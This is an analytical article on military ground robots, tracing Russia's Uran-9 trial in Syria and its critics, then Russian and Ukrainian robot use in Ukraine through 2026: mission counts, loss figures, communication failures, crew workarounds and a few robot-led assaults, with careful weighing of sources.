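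Even so, two of the figures are informative without a total. An hour and a half without control is long enough to lose the vehicle in most battles, even if it rarely happens. The control distance is an average, so it describes normal operation rather than an occasional breakdown.

The Uran-9's sensors could identify targets at no more than 2 km. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes Russian military analysts who had said that the army's new fire-support robots in general could destroy targets at up to 4 to 6 km. A separate optical station, the OCH-4, was supposed to detect enemy sights and observation devices, but it missed them and reported many things that weren't there. This is worse than a sensor that stops working, because the operator has to check each false alarm and still can't trust a clear screen. It is also the only listed fault that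 may have come from the machine's own detection errors rather than the operator's, although the published findings do not explain how the station worked.

The cannon's six "delays" may be a mistranslation of "stoppages", since the usual Russian term for a gun stoppage, *zaderzhka*, also means "delay". Defence Blog's summary of the BAE report and The National Interest both describe a lag between the command to fire and the shot, which would point to the control link or the onboard computer. But btvtinfo lists the delays under the operation of the gun, next to its outright failure, which better fits a jam, a fault that a faster radio would not have fixed.

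### What the public test video had shown

Some of this was visible before the robots left Russia. Bendett went back to a test video the defence ministry had released and noticed that the robot fired its machine guns while driving but its cannon only when stopped. The test range was a large field with a few obstacles, unlike a Syrian town.

A promotional video is weak evidence of what a machine cannot do, since the crew might have stopped before firing the cannon just to get a better picture. But the missing stabilisation was part of the Uran-9's design, so its engineers must have known about it, as Picatinny's had with SWORDS. Anyone who sat in the control station could see that the screens were monochrome. Driving the Uran-9 around a Russian town would have exposed the short control range. The wear on the rollers and springs is more likely to have taken long use on bad ground, so the Syrian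 trial may have revealed a problem there that a short demonstration could not.

Bendett also offers a more generous view, that Syria was the Uran-9's operational test and a useful one, since it produced a candid list of things to repair. Russia said it had tested nearly 200 types of weapons there, and a first field trial should be expected to reveal faults. On this view, the criticism applies to the two years of advertising before the test and to what the army did next.

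### The industry's reply and the years after Syria

The industry did not accept Anisimov's verdict. In September 2018 Jane's cited a source who said that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. Keller (2019) repeats the remark in *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* and dismisses it with an expletive. Jane's also reported that Kalashnikov, the arms company by then in charge of the robot, was improving its "range, response time, and data bandwidth". Those are largely improvements to the control link, the weakness Anisimov had listed first. The company's other change, doubling the thermobaric rockets from six to twelve, addressed none of the problems on his list.

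In January 2019, nine months after the conference, Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, announced that the Russian army had accepted the Uran-9 into service. Nine months is a short time to redesign a radio link, stabilise a turret, strengthen a suspension and test the result. According to Edmonds and Bendett, the army began acquiring the robot only in 2021 and claimed that the modernised version took the Syrian problems into account. It then used the Uran-9 in the Zapad-2021 exercise with Belarus, and a Russian general called its use there a success. Neither claim came with figures that could be compared with Anisimov's.

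Edmonds and Bendett finished their paper three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. They wrote that Russia's ground robots still needed an operator fairly close by, and that armed ones were unlikely to play a major part in a war there. Their prediction held for the Uran-9. Kohanets reported in October 2025 that there had been no verified combat use of it in Ukraine. In May 2026, Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Russia's army of robots* that the Uran-9 had dropped out of view, along with two other Russian combat robots, the Nerekhta and the Kungas.

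Both outlets are Ukrainian, and an absence of sightings had already misled people about Syria. But it is stronger evidence in Ukraine, where thousands of drones film the front every day and either side would publish pictures of a burning 12-ton robot. Regular use would have been noticed, although a few secret trials might have escaped notice.

No public document explains why Russia kept the Uran-9 at home. The upgrades may not have fixed its faults, or Russia may have had too few of the robots to make a difference. Russia also had a working alternative in the crewed infantry fighting vehicle, to which Ukrainska Pravda compares the Uran-9. This armoured carrier has a similar cannon, can carry soldiers, and does not stop when a radio link fails.

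### Anisimov's wider conclusions

Anisimov listed four problems that, in Bendett's summary, affected similar robots everywhere: little autonomy, little automation of command and maintenance, short communication range, and difficulty telling friend from foe. He also warned that an operator at a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around the robot and react in time, even with many cameras.

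The operator of a teleoperated robot has to tell friend from foe. A soldier on the spot can use the colour of an armband, a shouted answer or the knowledge that another platoon has just turned the corner, but the Uran-9's gunner had a blurred picture without colour. The published findings mention no attack on friendly troops, so Anisimov was probably describing a risk rather than an accident. More autonomy alone would not remove that risk, because software classifying people from the same pictures would have the same poor information.

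Because of these limits, he advised armies to use such robots only alongside other units, since a breakdown would endanger the mission, and to keep repair crews close. He thought they would do best to use a robot once, preferably from a fixed position, or to send it against a fortified target where they could accept losing it. In the longer term, he wanted secure communications, better optics and navigation that works without satellites. He expected robots to remain unfit for combat for another 10 to 15 years.

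### The grenade-launcher assault of 2024

The robots that Russia did send to fight in Ukraine were much smaller. Russian units began experimenting with them in 2023, mostly using modified Chinese models. According to Ukrainska Pravda, they carried supplies, collected the dead and wounded, and sometimes drove explosives up to Ukrainian positions.

In the spring of 2024, Russian forces attacked Ukraine's 53rd Mechanized Brigade with at least two small tracked robots armed with grenade launchers, and the Ukrainians destroyed them. Charter 97's *Russia Fails First Robotic Ground Assault*, which reprints a Forbes article, places the attack "somewhere around the ruins of Bakhmut". Ukrainska Pravda has a photograph, possibly of the same event, of one of the first Russian ground robots "being destroyed near Avdiivka", a town well to the south-west. Avdiivka is the more likely location because the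 53rd Brigade had fought in the battle for the town that winter, but this is an inference without a named village or a matched photograph to confirm it.

The cause of the failure is also uncertain. The Forbes article assumes that people controlled the robots by radio, which is very likely, and then describes a war game that the RAND Corporation, an American think-tank, ran in 2020. In it, a US company with 11 radio-controlled robots fought a Russian company. Hills and jammers repeatedly cut the robots' radio links, so the robots kept stopping and starting until enemy fire destroyed them. The game shows how such an attack could fail, but it is not evidence that jamming stopped the robots in 2024. Drones could have destroyed slow machines crossing open ground even if the radio signal had been perfect.

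### The Kurier and the loss of Starlink

By then Russia had begun to mass-produce a small robot of its own, the tracked Kurier. Some versions carry a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher, and others haul supplies, lay mines or carry jammers. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes the Kurier as benefiting from experience gained in Syria. That is doubtful, because Ukrainska Pravda traces the robot to volunteers in the Siberian city of Ulan-Ude, who later handed production to a company. Neither outlet mentions anyone passing Anisimov's findings to the volunteers.

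The Kurier still has some familiar faults. Internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda describe running gear problems in the Kurier and another model, the Bogomol, that caused overheating and electronic failures. The robots also struggled in rain, and their cameras and batteries broke down. Units repaired some of them at the front and sent others back to the manufacturer. These documents deserve more weight than most Ukrainian reporting on Russian equipment because the Russians wrote them for their own use. However, a Ukrainian newspaper chose what to quote.

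Communication was the harder problem. Russian units had been steering robots through Starlink terminals, which removed the limit on distance. In February 2026 most units lost that access when unregistered terminals stopped working. They went back to ordinary radio, and Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, conceded that robots were now losing their signal in any low-lying ground. Units responded with relay stations, escort drones and fibre-optic cable. A few soldiers climbed aboard and drove the robots themselves, which got the cargo delivered but exposed them to the danger the robots were meant to spare them.

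In 2021, Allik and colleagues wondered whether poor signals in cities would tempt Russia to let robots choose whom to kill without an operator. Five years later, Ukrainska Pravda and The Insider describe fixes for poor signals that all aim to reconnect the operator. Neither outlet reports a Russian ground robot that selects its own targets.

Weak communication links kept most Russian robots away from the fighting. One of the internal documents gives an average distance of 3 km per robot per week, which Ukrainska Pravda reasonably takes as a sign that they worked in the rear. Chadayev also blamed bureaucracy and commanders who were afraid to lose expensive equipment. By The Insider's figures, a Kurier chassis costs roughly $14,000, and the Russian state's payment for a dead soldier would buy 15 to 17 of them. Losing a robot therefore costs the state much less than losing a soldier, but the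 commander does not make the payment and may have to account for the robot.

### How many Russian robots Ukraine has hit

Ukraine's two official counts of Russian ground robot losses contradict each other, because the count for less than eleven months of 2026 is higher than the count for the entire war. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports both the claim of over 4,000 and a separate tally by the Ukrainian General Staff, which stood at 3,213 on 23 November for the whole period since 2022.

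The two counts may measure different things. If three drones strike the same robot, one office could record three hits and another a single loss. Some of the robots that Ukraine hit may also have returned to service after repair. Both explanations are guesses, and it is just as plausible that units overcounted because they wanted credit for their strikes.

Counts based on published photographs and videos are far lower. Ukrainska Pravda cites the tracking project Oryx's count of 69 Russian and 247 Ukrainian robots destroyed. The Insider, using Oryx and a second site, gives 71 and 207 as of 1 April 2026. These are minimum figures, and they are at least half a year older than the official ones. Ukrainska Pravda argues that video "inevitably" captures the destruction of a robot. If so, the official totals would mean there were thousands of clips that the trackers had not recorded by the spring.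 Units probably film many strikes that they never publish.

The two kinds of count also imply very different levels of Russian use. In May, a Ukrainian company commander with the call sign Pastor described Russia's use of ground robots as still experimental, which fits a few dozen confirmed losses. Thousands of hits in 2026 would mean that Russian use had grown enormously by November, or that observers in May had badly underestimated it. None of the totals separates armed robots from those carrying food and ammunition, so they are almost no help in judging how well armed robots fight.

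### Anisimov's forecast in 2026

Anisimov's 10 to 15 years end between 2028 and 2033. His forecast can be judged earlier, because he predicted that robots would be unfit throughout that time, and a clear success at any point counts against him. But sources report his prediction differently, which makes it harder to judge. In Bendett's summary, robots would be unable to take part in combat effectively. Defence Blog quotes him as referring to "classical types of combat operations", which presumably means ordinary attack and defence by regular units. Allik and colleagues attribute a milder view to Russian planners, who assumed that ground robots would not reach their full potential for 10 to 15 years but expected some to be in use by 2025, for example in cities.

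Bendett's version has proved wrong in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, four times as many as in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Most were not combat missions. A Ukrainian officer told The Insider earlier in the year that 47 percent of missions were for supply and evacuation and about 25 percent for engineering, leaving about 28 percent for combat and special tasks. If that share still held in October, it would be about 8,400 missions. Even if only a small fraction of them achieved anything, armed robots were taking an effective part in combat eight years after Anisimov spoke.

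Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without any soldiers, to attack Russian lines near Lyman, according to Russian accounts reported in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones defeated the attack, though Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects that a later attempt might get through. The failure suggests that robots could not yet reliably take ground on their own against a prepared opponent. It does not prove that they cannot do so at all, especially as Ukraine has reported smaller successes.

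Much of Anisimov's practical advice proved sound. Both armies use robots as moving bombs, the one-way role he proposed. Russian forces have parked robots carrying jammers in front of their troops, which is close to the stationary use he preferred. Near Pokrovsk, a Ukrainian supply robot lasted two trips on average, so its users had to treat it as nearly disposable.

His main mistake was assuming that robots would have to become much better before they were useful. He was judging a 12-ton vehicle that needed its own transporter and repair crew, and that could ruin an operation if it broke down. A robot that costs as much as a used car can break down far more often and still be worth sending, as long as the unit has another one. Satellite links and relays increased the control distance, but the robots gained little autonomy.

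His forecast fits Russia better than Ukraine. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the Battlefield"; Буренок, 2025), published in a Russian armaments journal, still treats the robotisation of ground combat as a project for the future. It proposes robotisation as a remedy for the weak performance of existing weapons and lists the scientific problems that researchers must solve first. A year later, Chadayev's complaints were more mundane: he wanted cheaper robots, a communications network that covered the front, and commanders willing to lose a machine.

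## Signal loss and workarounds in Ukraine's robot fleet

Ukraine already has much of what Chadayev wanted for Russia: cheap robots, satellite links for controlling them, and commanders who expect to lose machines. Its ground robots completed 203,019 missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. People drove the robots remotely on nearly all of these missions. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) cites the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most systems called autonomous follow a preset path or steer around simple obstacles. When a Ukrainian robot fails to arrive, the cause is therefore more likely to be the control link, the ground or a Russian drone than a decision by software.

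### What the official count includes

Bidochko reports more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, or one every three and a half minutes. That rate implies that the count began in January. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports 25,143 missions in August, more than three times January's 7,511. Growth had almost stopped by November, when the total of 31,769 was only about 1 percent above October's.

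Most of these trips carried supplies or casualties. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, logistics and evacuation make up about 95 percent of tasks and combat makes up 2 percent. At that rate, about 630 of October's missions would have been combat, far fewer than the roughly 8,400 combat and special missions implied by The Insider's figure. The lower figure is probably closer for the whole fleet, since Farrell also describes the vast majority of missions as simple supply runs. UNITED24 Media labels the entire total "logistics and evacuation", so it may include no combat missions. The supply runs are still useful evidence about armed robots because both depend on the same kinds of link and cross the same ground.

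Crews record each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management system, and specialists at Brave1, a state defence-technology cluster, verify the result. The unit then earns points to spend on equipment. Verification makes missions harder to fabricate, but Farrell describes the points as a reward for successful missions, so the totals leave out robots that set out and didn't get through.

### How often robots fail to arrive

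The most pessimistic estimate comes from an unnamed Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank. He said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, and he blamed Russian drones and rough terrain. The institute does not specify the conditions or the number of missions behind the estimate.

It cannot be an average for the whole fleet. If only one mission in five succeeded, October's 31,398 successes would have required:

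31,398 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 157,000 attempts, of which about 125,600 failed

Even if only one failure in ten destroyed the robot, Ukraine would have lost more than 12,000 robots in a month. It planned to buy about 50,000 in the whole year. The officer was probably describing the worst sectors, where his estimate is believable.

Figures for lost robots come from people with more direct knowledge, although each covers only part of the front. Maksym Vasylchenko, who heads the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade had reported losing two to five ground robots a day. This figure is third-hand, since Bidochko repeats it from an interview, and Vasylchenko has a commercial interest because he sells replacements. Andriy Kushnerov, an officer in the Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, says in LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* that a brigade keeping its logistics more or less normal must expect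 to lose at least one robot a day, and that losing thirty a month is a good result.

The robot company of the 32nd Mechanized Brigade has published successes and losses together, which is rare. Its commander, call sign Witcher, says in RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026) that it has completed more than 500 missions and lost 38 robots, or about 13 successes for each robot lost. If every loss ended a failed mission and nothing else went wrong, the success rate would be 93 percent:

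500 ÷ (500 + 38) ≈ 0.93

The true rate is probably lower, because other robots got stuck and crews retrieved them later. Witcher also equates the 38 robots with 38 lives saved, which assumes that a soldier would have made each of those trips and died on it. Without robots, a commander might have cancelled some of them.

In Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*, the First Separate Medical Battalion describes bringing out a man 33 days after he was wounded. The battalion lost six robots, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units, in six failed attempts before the seventh succeeded. A log of successes would record one rescue and omit the six failures. The Modern War Institute article also overstates the distance, placing the pickup 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, when the battalion gave that figure as the total length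 of the route.

### Why a robot on the ground loses its link

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers the robot itself fairly simple and communication the hardest problem. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he lists terrain, buildings, tree lines and cover as obstacles. An aerial drone can climb until nothing stands between it and its pilot. A ground robot's antenna is rarely much more than a metre above the road, so a low rise or a row of houses can block the signal. Operators also have good reason to keep the robot behind such obstacles, because they hide it from Russian drones.

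Longer routes have made this worse. Manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, according to Bidochko, while supply and evacuation routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres and sometimes further. The routes grew because Russian drones, including some controlled through fibre-optic cable and therefore immune to jamming, began attacking vehicles much further behind the front. The area where drones threaten vehicles expanded from a few kilometres deep to as many as 20 in about a year, according to Lowy Institute reporting from 2025.

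Procurement could not keep up with units' changing needs. In an interview published by Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, an industry figure said that most robots take four to eight months to get from the manufacturer to a combat unit, while the distances and loads that units need change every two months. A robot that met the requirement when it left the factory may therefore be two to four changes out of date when it arrives. The authorities approved the design of Witcher's first robots, a model called Krampus, in 2023, but he did not receive them until September 2025. By then, the Russians could easily jam them and intercept their video. The manufacturer redesigned the robot after Witcher visited the factory.

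Starlink removes the distance limit, but the terminal needs a clear view of the sky, which trees and tall buildings block. The terminal also uses GPS to work out its position, so heavy GPS jamming can cut the connection completely. Since mid-2026, Russia has fielded jammers that flood Starlink's own frequencies. These jammers are aimed at long-range aerial drones but affect any ground robot that uses the same service.

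Even an undisturbed terminal may not carry enough data. Satellite services give most of their capacity to downloads because most internet customers download far more than they send. A teleoperated robot needs the reverse, since it sends far more data as video than it receives as commands. Bidochko writes that Starlink's uplink, which carries the video, is often too weak for a continuous picture from a combat robot.

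The link may then still work, but with too much delay for the operator to drive the robot. A co-founder of Lanka Robotics, which makes navigation software, told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua that a delay of one or two seconds can be enough to lose the robot. At 15 kilometres per hour, which Bidochko gives as a typical top speed, a robot covers about eight metres in two seconds, far enough to leave the road or drop into a crater the operator has not yet seen.

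Some interruptions have more ordinary causes. Soldiers quoted in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* complained of antennas that shook loose and radio controls that stopped working when a friendly drone flew nearby. The motion of driving could also trip one robot's safety cutoff switch, which could leave the robot stopped in the open.

### What the robot does when the link drops

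Beskrestnov says that a robot that loses its control channel either stops or enters an "uncontrolled state". He does not define that state, but the term would fit a robot that keeps executing the last command it received. In both cases, the robot becomes an easy target.

Stopping is the simplest response to a lost link, and it works well when the interruption is short. The robot stays where the operator last saw it, and the operator can resume driving when the picture returns. Stopping works badly when the robot's location caused the signal loss. Behind a thick row of trees, for example, the signal may never come back, and the operator cannot order the robot to move.

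The remedy for signal loss is to let the robot drive itself for a short distance. Lanka Robotics sells a module that compares camera images with the terrain and can keep the robot on course or return it to the last point where it had a connection. In TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics*, the company says the system can drive fully autonomously for 100 metres without a link or GPS. The module does not aim or fire weapons.

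A hundred metres is less than 1 percent of a 15-kilometre route, but it would get a robot past a belt of trees or a tall building. It would not help much against a jammer that covers several kilometres. The figure is also the maker's claim, with no count of how often the robot got through or drove into a ditch. Going back is usually safer than driving on because the robot has just crossed that ground, but the connection there may have failed as well.

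Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing the link among current development priorities, so most of the fleet presumably still lacks it. Robots without this ability depend on someone to restore the connection or fetch them.

### The Bizon evacuation near Pokrovsk

In March 2026, Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade published footage of a rescue in which a robot lost contact while carrying a wounded soldier. He had stepped on a mine while moving between positions and lost a foot. Other soldiers gave him first aid and got him to a dugout. Mines and drones made the route too dangerous for an ordinary vehicle, so the brigade sent a Bizon, a ground robot that carries a casualty in a closed capsule.

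Levytska (2026) gives the fullest account, in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*. The planned route was 12 kilometres each way. Soldiers had loaded the wounded man, and the robot had covered about half the route, when the crew was told that many drones were overhead and that they should hide the robot. Roadside nets made it difficult to turn into the forest, so the crew stopped the robot on the road, where an FPV drone hit it.

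The brigade had no contact for 10 to 15 minutes. Its commander reported that they had probably lost the robot and that someone needed to send up a drone to look. About five minutes later, the wounded man called the commander to say he had no "new holes". Soldiers from the neighbouring 68th Brigade took over the evacuation, and the wounded man reached a medical post. The whole operation lasted about 12 hours.

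ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), from the Ukrainian army's news outlet, differs on two points. It reports that the drone hit the robot while it was moving, and it quotes the commander as saying that the man jumped out and reached the neighbouring unit's position himself. In both accounts, people completed the rescue. Bidochko's shorter version omits this, so a reader could easily conclude that the Bizon brought him all the way back.

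An explosion broke the contact, so the episode is poor evidence about jamming or terrain. ArmyInform reports that the crew lost the voice connection to the capsule, but it is unclear whether the operator also lost control of the vehicle. Neither account mentions automatic driving, which might have made matters worse. If the man had already climbed out, a robot that returned by itself would have left him behind and drawn the search to the wrong place.

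The crew's decision to stop is also hard to judge. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* describes an earlier evacuation in which the crew noticed a Russian drone and sped up instead. An FPV drone hit that robot too, after about four kilometres, and soldiers from a nearby unit again collected the casualty. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026) reports that another robot took a direct hit near Pokrovsk in February 2026 and still brought out two wounded men. Three published rescues cannot show whether stopping or speeding up is safer, but they suggest that the armoured capsule protects casualties well enough to justify its weight.

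The 12-hour duration of the brigade's operation is more informative. At 15 kilometres per hour, a robot would cover 24 kilometres in just over an hour and a half. The operation took more than seven times as long, and the robot did not finish the route. Levytska mentions bad weather, tangled netting and the halt, but does not say how much time each took. A planner who relied on the robot's speed would badly underestimate how long the link must hold and a wounded man must wait.

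### What the workarounds cost

Crews rarely use robots as delivered. Kushnerov says that everything supplied in 2025 arrived without Starlink and was "rubbish" until units fitted their own. A technology specialist with the Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press that soldiers have to modify almost every model before they can use it.

Much of the detail on workarounds comes from an article for CEPA, a Washington think-tank, in which the journalist David Kirichenko follows a robot company of the 92nd Assault Brigade near Kharkiv. The table combines the company's practices with those of other units.

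| Workaround | Problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several links on one robot | Any single link can fail | Extra equipment, and workshop time before the first mission |
| Aircraft carrying a relay | Short range and blocked signals | Another aircraft to keep in the air |
| Second robot carrying a relay | Same | Another robot within reach of Russian drones |
| Fibre-optic cable | Jamming | Limited distance, and a cable that can snag or break |
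| Aerial drone as the robot's eyes | Jammed GPS and a narrow camera view | Another pilot, and several batteries on a long trip |
| Driving at night | Russian drones | Harder navigation, and night cameras that many robots lack |
| Recovery robot | Stranded robots | A second robot at risk |
| Recovery team | Same | Soldiers in the area that the robot was meant to keep them out of |

The 92nd's delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best. Its usual signal range is about seven kilometres, less than half of a 15-kilometre route. A small aircraft carrying a transmitter extends this to 30 kilometres. Longer routes therefore depend on the aircraft, so bad flying weather or a Russian interceptor can stop a ground delivery.

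Crews use aerial drones to make up for the ground robots' poor view. An operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade, call sign Sid, has only a front camera on his robot. "We cannot see what is in the sky," he says in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. When GPS fails, Eugene, who commands the 92nd's robot company, has his crews steer by the picture from a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter. But a Mavic flies for well under an hour on one battery, while the 32nd Brigade's robot trips last 4 to 18 hours.

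The robots still need people to operate and support them. The 92nd used a driver and a navigator for one robot, and another soldier to bring it forward by van. The 32nd needs ten pilots for five robots because pilots have to rest during long trips, and it needs other people to prepare the robots. The Modern War Institute adds a workshop of ten to twelve people for each unmanned systems battalion, though the workshop also serves aerial drones. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that the robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. They do move people away from the front, so the operator survives when a robot is destroyed.

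Soldiers still face danger when they recover robots. Sid's unit has to walk several kilometres under the threat of drones when a robot bogs down or its battery dies. The manual gives a range of 20 kilometres on one charge, but in deep mud and snow the battery may last only for the outward trip. The Russians know that someone will come for a stuck robot, and Witcher's company found that they had landed an armed drone beside one to ambush the rescuers. The company now sends its own drone to check the area first.

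Witcher once went out with two comrades to retrieve two robots that had failed on the way to a wounded soldier. Tangled wire had cracked a track on one, and the other had an electronic fault. The men removed the cameras and the Starlink terminal, but the fog that had hidden them lifted, and their vehicle left without them. They sat through rocket fire, decided to bring out the wounded soldier themselves, and covered 15 kilometres in bursts, hiding from drones. The wounded man got out, but the failure of robots meant to keep people off that route had put three more soldiers on it.

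The 92nd has a less dangerous way to recover stranded robots. Its engineers welded a hook to a robot, named it Mr. Hook, and used it to tow a stranded machine weighing nearly 270 kilograms with its load. Hooking on took several attempts. A failed attempt does little harm when nobody is standing beside the robot, but the tow robot needs its own working link where the first robot stopped, and it can get stuck too.

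### What the successes credit to the robot

Eugene gave the clearest comparison of robots with and without this support. He once helped another unit, which relied only on Starlink, bring a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. The connection dropped about every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours. He thought 95 of 100 such missions would fail. His own company, which used several links and a navigator, got a robot to the front line in less than an hour.

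His 95 percent figure is a guess from one bad trip, and he was comparing a rival method with his own on a different route. The casualty still got through, so the trip would count as a success like any other, even though the link was nearly useless.

The count also leaves out missions that commanders decide not to attempt. On the day described in the CEPA article, the 92nd postponed evacuating a casualty and made a supply run instead. It rescued him and a second casualty the next night. Waiting was probably good judgement, but it means the robots mainly go out when conditions suit them. A success rate based only on missions that were launched would overstate how often a robot is available when someone needs it.

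Failures sometimes become public, usually when the unit can present them as a rescue. The 25th Brigade, which also used the Bizon, released a video of soldiers recovering robots that had not reached their destinations near Pokrovsk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated* (2026), the soldiers joke about a damaged wheel: "One limb has been amputated… the Starlink is gone." The robot will return to work, and its next delivery will earn points.

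The mission totals measure what robots, crews, drones and workshops achieve together. The workarounds don't make those totals false, because soldiers at the front need water and ammunition whether a relay aircraft or a better antenna helped deliver them. But it would be a mistake to credit the robot alone, as a foreign army might if it bought the same model without the crews, drones and workshops that support it.

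Kushnerov estimates that only around ten of about 100 Ukrainian brigades make the best use of ground robots, and those have established workshops and infrastructure. They also attract more publicity and money, so they may simply have more robots to lose. But a commander from Kushnerov's own battalion, identified as Nazar in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, says that many models perform well in trials and then fail on their first real mission, with overheated electronics, weak components or running gear full of mud. A brigade with more robots would still need people who can rebuild them.

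Competitions are no substitute for such missions. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* describes Wild UGV, a competition held in the Lviv region in late 2026, where twenty military teams drove robots through mud and over logs and evacuated a simulated casualty. These tasks are a fair test of a robot's suspension and its driver's skill, but Lviv is hundreds of kilometres from the front, and no crew had to maintain a video feed for 12 hours while Russian forces tried to cut it.

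## Ukrainian robots attacking and holding ground without infantry, 2024 to 2026

Most Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies, but a few have attacked or held positions in place of infantry. Four of these actions have drawn particular attention: an assault by robots and aerial drones in December 2024, the capture of two prisoners in July 2025, a machine-gun robot's 45 days of guard duty later that year, and an attack by 28 armed robots near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. Ukrainian units announced the first three, which succeeded. The attack near Lyman failed and became public through Russian Telegram channels.

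People remotely drove the robots and fired their weapons in the first three actions, and probably in the fourth, so "unmanned" means only that no Ukrainian soldiers went in with the robots. Long autonomous drives were still a novelty in November 2026, when UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reported one of nearly 20 kilometres.

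### The Khartiia brigade's assault at Hlyboke

In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia, attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, in northern Kharkiv region. Russian assault groups were using these positions to support their attacks. The brigade had started planning in July. It studied the terrain and the radio environment to find usable routes, and rehearsed extensively because some operators had to coordinate several machines at once.

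Six months later, the US Army's training command published an assessment, *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025). It describes large aerial drones that watched the area, laid mines and relayed communications, while FPV drones helped the ground robots find their targets. Some ground robots reportedly carried heavy machine guns. Others carried anti-tank mines and exploded at Russian strongpoints. The attack dislodged the Russians, and Ukrainian soldiers then moved in to hold the ground.

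Boyer's official American assessment provides little independent confirmation, because its endnotes cite mostly press reports that relied on the brigade. For example, the loss count comes from an article in UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, which said that two machines got stuck in mud and Russian fire destroyed none. Boyer concludes from this that Ukraine had suppressed the Russian air defences, which doesn't follow, since the Russians may have missed. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* summarises Ukrainian-supplied footage that The Wall Street Journal watched. In it, Russian FPV drones dived at the ground robots, and one nearly destroyed a robot, which fired back at the Russian line.

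The Journal also reported 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots, whereas Boyer counts more than 50 machines of all kinds. If both figures are about right, aerial drones made up most of the force. Boyer lists AI-assisted targeting among the brigade's preparations, but the endnote cites a general study of Ukrainian autonomous warfare, which is poor evidence that Khartiia used such software in this attack.

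The result is fairly credible. A brigade spokesperson told the Journal that soldiers found Russian bodies when they entered the position, and the footage shows a real fight. But nobody outside the brigade has published a count of the defenders or shown which machines killed them.

### The prisoners of July 2025

The next summer, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a trench in the Kharkiv region with robots after Ukrainian infantry had already tried to storm it. Mykola Zinkevych, the junior lieutenant who commanded the robot attack, says the army had lost soldiers there.

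Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes several small robots driving up a grassy valley, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one robot rushed in and blew up while the others waited. According to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*, the first two blasts left part of the dugout standing, and the brigade was about to send in another explosive robot. Then a piece of cardboard appeared with the words "We want to surrender". Two Russians came out, and an aerial drone led them down the road to waiting Ukrainian infantry.

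This is the best-supported of the four actions. A video shows the surrender, and two live prisoners are harder to exaggerate than an estimate of enemy dead. But the brigade supplied both the video and the account of what happened before filming began. The published accounts also leave out who held the trench afterwards. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy later cited the attack as proof that unmanned systems could seize Russian positions by themselves, but Deccan Herald adds that soldiers have to go in after such an operation to hold the ground, or at least to change the batteries.

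Zelenskyy made his remarks in April 2026, about nine months after the attack. In the headline of its commentary that same month, RAND wrote that robots had "just" captured a Russian position. It was probably the same position, so a reader who took "just" literally could count one capture twice.

### The machine gun at the crossroads

In the third action, a robot defended ground that Ukraine already held. Zinkevych (call sign Makar) commands NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground robots. The company used a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a Browning heavy machine gun, to guard a contested crossroads in place of an infantry team. According to the corps, as reported in ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), operators in a secure shelter ran the robot for 45 days, the Russians neither infiltrated nor captured the position, and Ukraine lost nobody.

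A corps spokesperson explained how the defence worked in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Aerial drones watched the approaches and reported any movement. After someone confirmed a threat, the operator, about 10 kilometres away, received a signal and opened fire.

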